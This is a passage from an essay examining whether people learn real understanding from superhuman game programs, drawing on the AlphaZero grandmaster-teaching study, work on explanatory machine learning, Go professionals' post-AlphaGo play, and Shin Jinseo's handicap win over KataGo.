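at every step t. Here z is the list of activations, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The total then measures something that the better line has more of, such as active pieces. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The procedure also keeps as many weights as possible at zero, so that each v picks out little besides the idea itself.

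The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Most of the candidate ideas were still useless, because they fitted only one position or couldn't be taught. To filter these out, the researchers took a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training, trained it on some of the positions that illustrated each idea, and tested it on others. Before these lessons, it agreed with the finished program's choice in fewer than 20 percent of the positions for that idea. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

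They then checked whether the remaining ideas were new to people. They tried to rebuild each v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. That removed another 27.1 percent, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the candidates. An idea that passes this check is hard to build from AlphaZero's representations of grandmasters' games, but a grandmaster might still know the idea and seldom get a chance to use it.

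### Four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four ideas in three stages, with four puzzles per idea at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines shown, and finally solved new puzzles built on the same ideas. The puzzles were split at random between those used before the teaching and those used after, and none was labelled with its idea. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

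| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper reports a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would fit 7 out of 16 rather than 7 out of 15.

Everyone improved, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. Of the 13 ideas, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. If the teaching had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would be eight or more rises about 5 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. But a total gain of 11 puzzles, made up of eight rises and two falls in whole numbers, must have a standard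 error of at least about 0.32. The gain may still be more than luck, though by a much smaller margin than reported.

The study also had no control group, so it shows how the players did after the teaching but not how they would have done without it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have been easier, and that the teaching may only have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. Suppose a player picks the most natural move half the time, and otherwise chooses evenly between two others, one of which is AlphaZero's. He scores 25 percent. If he learns only that the natural move is always wrong, he scores 50 percent, close to what the four players achieved together. Schut and colleagues reply that players this strong already look for unusual moves routinely, and so are harder to prime. That seems reasonable, but the scores can't confirm it.

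The puzzles make this problem worse because every one of them illustrated one of AlphaZero's surprising ideas, so a player who became too ready to reject natural moves would not have scored lower on them. That habit would hurt the player in ordinary games, just as making Leela's network less cautious made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

Even with four players, the experiment could have included a control. Each player could have studied half of his ideas and taken the final test on all of them. If he improved just as much on the ideas he hadn't studied, the teaching must have had a general effect. The researchers did make a similar comparison with the pupil networks. Networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on one idea. But the networks trained on one idea also did better on random positions, so some of the benefit was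 general.

### An idea that nobody could quite name

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop his bishop to e3, a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then moved the bishop back to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points for six. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

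This explanation of the detour to g5 is good because it is true according to AlphaZero's calculations, is short, and covers what would happen if one pawn stood elsewhere. Schut and colleagues wrote it, but the grandmaster had only the lines to study. The researchers had decided against written descriptions because a description can introduce errors of its own.

A second puzzle for the same idea features a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers suggest that the idea is to use threats for long-term ends, but they say that their descriptions may miss part of it and that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Yet the grandmaster who worked on this idea went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

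The new puzzles had different solutions from the old ones, so if the teaching worked, the players must have learned something that the two sets share. That favours the view that general principles explain moves, but only if players can use a principle that nobody can state. It gives less support to the tree view, because the players saw only short pieces of the tree, and those pieces helped them with positions that weren't in it.

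The view that explanations must report what produced the move also gets some support. The lines came from AlphaZero's own search and the weights from its activations, so nobody made up a reason afterwards. But the players never saw the weights, and what they learned may have been a rougher idea that leads to the same answers.

This comes closer to measuring understanding than any other evidence about superhuman systems, because the players faced new positions alone. Their scores are better evidence than their comments. They called the moves "clever" and "very interesting", but they could have said the same about ideas they would never find at the board. One player, for example, said that a solution he had just seen was hard to spot.

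### A true rule can make people worse

Schut and colleagues gave their players lines without rules, but other researchers have tested what happens when people get the rule itself. Michie, who wrote about the "human window", proposed in the 1980s that the highest grade of machine learning should require a machine to state what it has learned in a form that makes people better at the task than they would become by studying the same examples alone.

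Ai, Muggleton and colleagues turned that standard into a measurement in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020). A program learned logical rules for playing simple games, and human participants then tried to learn the games with or without the program's rules. The measure is

explanatory effect = (score with the machine's rule) − (score from learning unaided)

A positive effect means the rule helped. In some conditions the effect was negative, even though the rules were correct.

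Whether a rule helped or harmed learners depended on how many possible rules they had to choose among to find the right one, and on how much work the rule took to apply. The number of possibilities mattered because people have to piece a rule together rather than simply absorb it. A rule did harm when there were too many possibilities and it offered no shortcut for applying it. Only rules that were short and simple to apply helped.

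Noughts and crosses has a simple example of such a shortcut. The rule "play a move after which you can win whatever your opponent does" is true and short, but with seven squares free there are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ways to play just the next three moves. Another rule is "play a move that makes two lines of two at once, each with its third square empty, unless your opponent is about to win". Your opponent can block only one of those lines. A player can check whether a move fits this second rule by looking at the board, without imagining any replies.

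It may seem odd that a true rule could leave someone worse off than no rule. But suppose the rule takes 20 small steps, and a learner does each one correctly 97 percent of the time. She gets through all of them without a slip in

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

of her attempts. If her own rough habits were right 65 percent of the time, she would have done better to ignore the rule.

These results favour the version of the principle view that counts the work of applying a principle as well as its length. They also favour the view that an explanation depends on the listener, because a computer would use either rule for noughts and crosses without error. The experiments show how little a learner may gain from an explanation in the tree view's sense, but they don't refute that view, because it separates explanation from comprehension.

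Ai and colleagues had participants play for themselves and compared them with unaided learners, a control that the grandmaster study lacked. But the games were simple enough for a short rule to exist, and the experiments can't show whether such a rule would cover move 37.

### Better moves before move 60

Professional Go players have been learning from programs for years. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's own choice. The gap between the two shrank after programs surpassed people. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, and these new moves became better.

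Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon tradition and explore. In an earlier paper, Shin, Kim and Kim argued that players gained more from Leela Zero than from AlphaGo because Leela Zero showed them its reasoning, which in practice means its lines and estimates. If so, seeing part of the search tree teaches more than seeing the move alone. But anyone could use Leela Zero to look up a recommended move in any position, so memorizing moves could also explain the improvement.

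The measure doesn't distinguish between those two, because it scores a move by a program's evaluation of it, and a move copied from a program scores well. The count of new moves has a similar flaw, because it counts the first professional to copy an invasion that only programs had played as an innovator.

TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who studies with these programs, disputes the whole conclusion in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025). TuesdayBornWhale went back to the study's data and found that all the improvement came before move 60, when a player can often still follow moves learned at home. Professionals' play did not improve after that point, when most games are decided.

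An average over the whole game hides this. Suppose a professional makes 120 moves and used to lose half a point on each. She memorises the program's openings, and now loses only 0.2 points on each of her first 30 moves and half a point on the other 90, as before. Her average loss is now

(30 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.5) / 120 = 0.425

which is 15 percent lower, although she plays no better in any position she hasn't studied.

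The split at move 60 is a rough version of the test by new positions. The professionals appear to have failed it, but their later positions may have become harder. 세계일보's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, a Korean newspaper report from March 2026, quotes an official of the Korean Go association who says that fights in the centre have become more common. He says that people can't follow a program's sequence all the way, and that a fight often breaks out where they leave it. If professionals now lose half a point per move in positions where they would once have lost more, they have learned something that the average after move 60 doesn't show. Skill in the first 60 moves may also involve more than memory, because opponents vary their play there too.

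The records therefore measure performance and can't show whether anyone understands more. They are not evidence for any one view of explanation over another, because nobody knows what the players were thinking when they chose the moves.

### Where the memorised moves run out

Accounts from players partly support the sceptical reading. Michelle Kim's article for MIT Technology Review, *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, reports that professionals now train to reproduce the programs' moves as closely as they can, even when they don't know the reasons for them. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind those moves (quoted in *Article*, a forum thread started by Matovic, 2026).

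One top player says in the same passages that studying with a program is less about reasoning through each move than about acquiring a gut feeling. Her remark is a problem for the view that only stated principles explain. If her feeling guides her to the right moves in new positions, she has learned something real about Go, even though she couldn't tell a pupil why those moves are good. The grandmasters may likewise have learned something real about chess.

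Ryu Dong-wan, a 4-dan professional Go player, runs a school in Seoul where about 30 young players train to become professionals. In a newspaper interview, 경향신문's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*, he says that programs give the answer quickly and comfortably, and that children who rely on them may stop thinking for themselves. He warns that a child who turns to a program before she has a basic grasp of the game may end up able to solve only the problems she already knows. One of his pupils, aged 17, calls the programs a source of model answers but says the important thing is to grasp the concept and be able to apply it.

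Ryu hasn't compared pupils who use programs with pupils who don't, and teachers complained about rote learning long before AlphaGo. Lee Sedol is more hopeful. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that he told a conference in September 2026 that Go has shown people's abilities rise quickly as they understand and learn from AI. He described the gap between himself and today's best player, Shin Jinseo, as the distance between heaven and earth. That may be true of Shin, but it is little evidence about the average professional.

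Chess players sometimes test whether their opponents understand the moves they have memorised. Jacobs reports in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, the 18-year-old Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa chose an opening move that engines had long considered flawed. His opponent had to think for himself, and lost. One game proves very little, but the tactic makes sense only if players who prepare with engines know their moves better than the reasons for them. Freestyle chess goes further by shuffling the starting position, which makes memorised openings largely useless.

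### Two stones against KataGo

In 2026, ten years after Lee's match, Shin Jinseo won two of three games against KataGo with a handicap in his favor. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the handicap. Shin started each game with two black stones on the board, and KataGo received only half a point of komi. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, in an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, estimates that advantage at about 18 points.

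It isn't usually enough. Morse says that Fine Art, another leading program, wins about 90 percent of its casual online games against professionals at the same handicap. If Shin had a 10 percent chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three with a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 0.03

So he probably had a much better chance than that. But this was a serious match with a large prize, while the casual games allow only a minute per move. The organisers had also switched off some of KataGo's handicap features. One steers it toward moves that a weaker opponent will find hard to answer, and another lets it keep calculating during the opponent's turn.

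In the second game, KataGo started a notoriously complicated corner sequence, and Shin got through it without a mistake because he had memorised KataGo's answers. By then much of the board was full, which suits a player who is ahead. Later he had to fight KataGo in a position he can't have prepared, so he could no longer copy its moves, and he held his own. Morse says no human had survived such a fight against it. In the third game, Shin gave up points on purpose to keep the position simple. He won by 11.5 points, so he lost only about 7 points of his original lead. Encircling KataGo's stones played no part in either win.

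Simplifying helped Shin against this opponent, though a perfect player would not have needed to do it. KataGo estimated that the simplifying moves were small losses. To choose them, Shin had to know which complications he would handle worse than KataGo, which he could not learn from value estimates.

Morse thinks Shin reads sequences more accurately than KataGo but, unlike KataGo, can't tell which of several sequences leaves him in the best position when they all leave him ahead by seven to nine points. If Morse is right, having the sequences isn't enough to choose between them, even for the best player in the world. That counts against the tree view as an account of what people learn from, at least when the tree stops before the end of the game.

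Shin's comments on his championship games are better evidence of understanding than the match, which measured performance. According to Morse, Shin sometimes names the move that KataGo recommends, says he believes it is an error, and gives the move he thinks is right. He could not do this by copying KataGo. Deeper analysis could show how often he is right, but Lantz's interview gives no figures.

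### Guessing before looking

Morse describes making the test part of his ordinary study. He forms a theory about a position and uses it to predict, for example, that KataGo will rate his idea half a point higher than the usual move. Then he enters the idea. If KataGo rates it as losing three points, his theory was wrong somewhere, and he looks for the error before making another prediction. KataGo's evaluations don't include reasons, so he can use them only to check whether his own reasons lead to the right answer.

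A player who looks at KataGo's move before making her own guess has nothing to check against it. She plays through the line and finds that it makes sense, so she may never learn that she wouldn't have found the move herself.

The method suits strong players best. When Morse guesses that a move gains half a point, he bases the guess on an idea about what the stones are doing, so if the guess is wrong, he knows which idea to doubt. A beginner can also guess, but if KataGo's estimate drops by three points, she may not know which of her assumptions to change. Morse thinks players below dan level, where the strong amateur ranks begin, have become far too confident that a move is right when KataGo agrees with it. He advises them to play as if KataGo weren't there and to ask themselves after a game what they might try next time.
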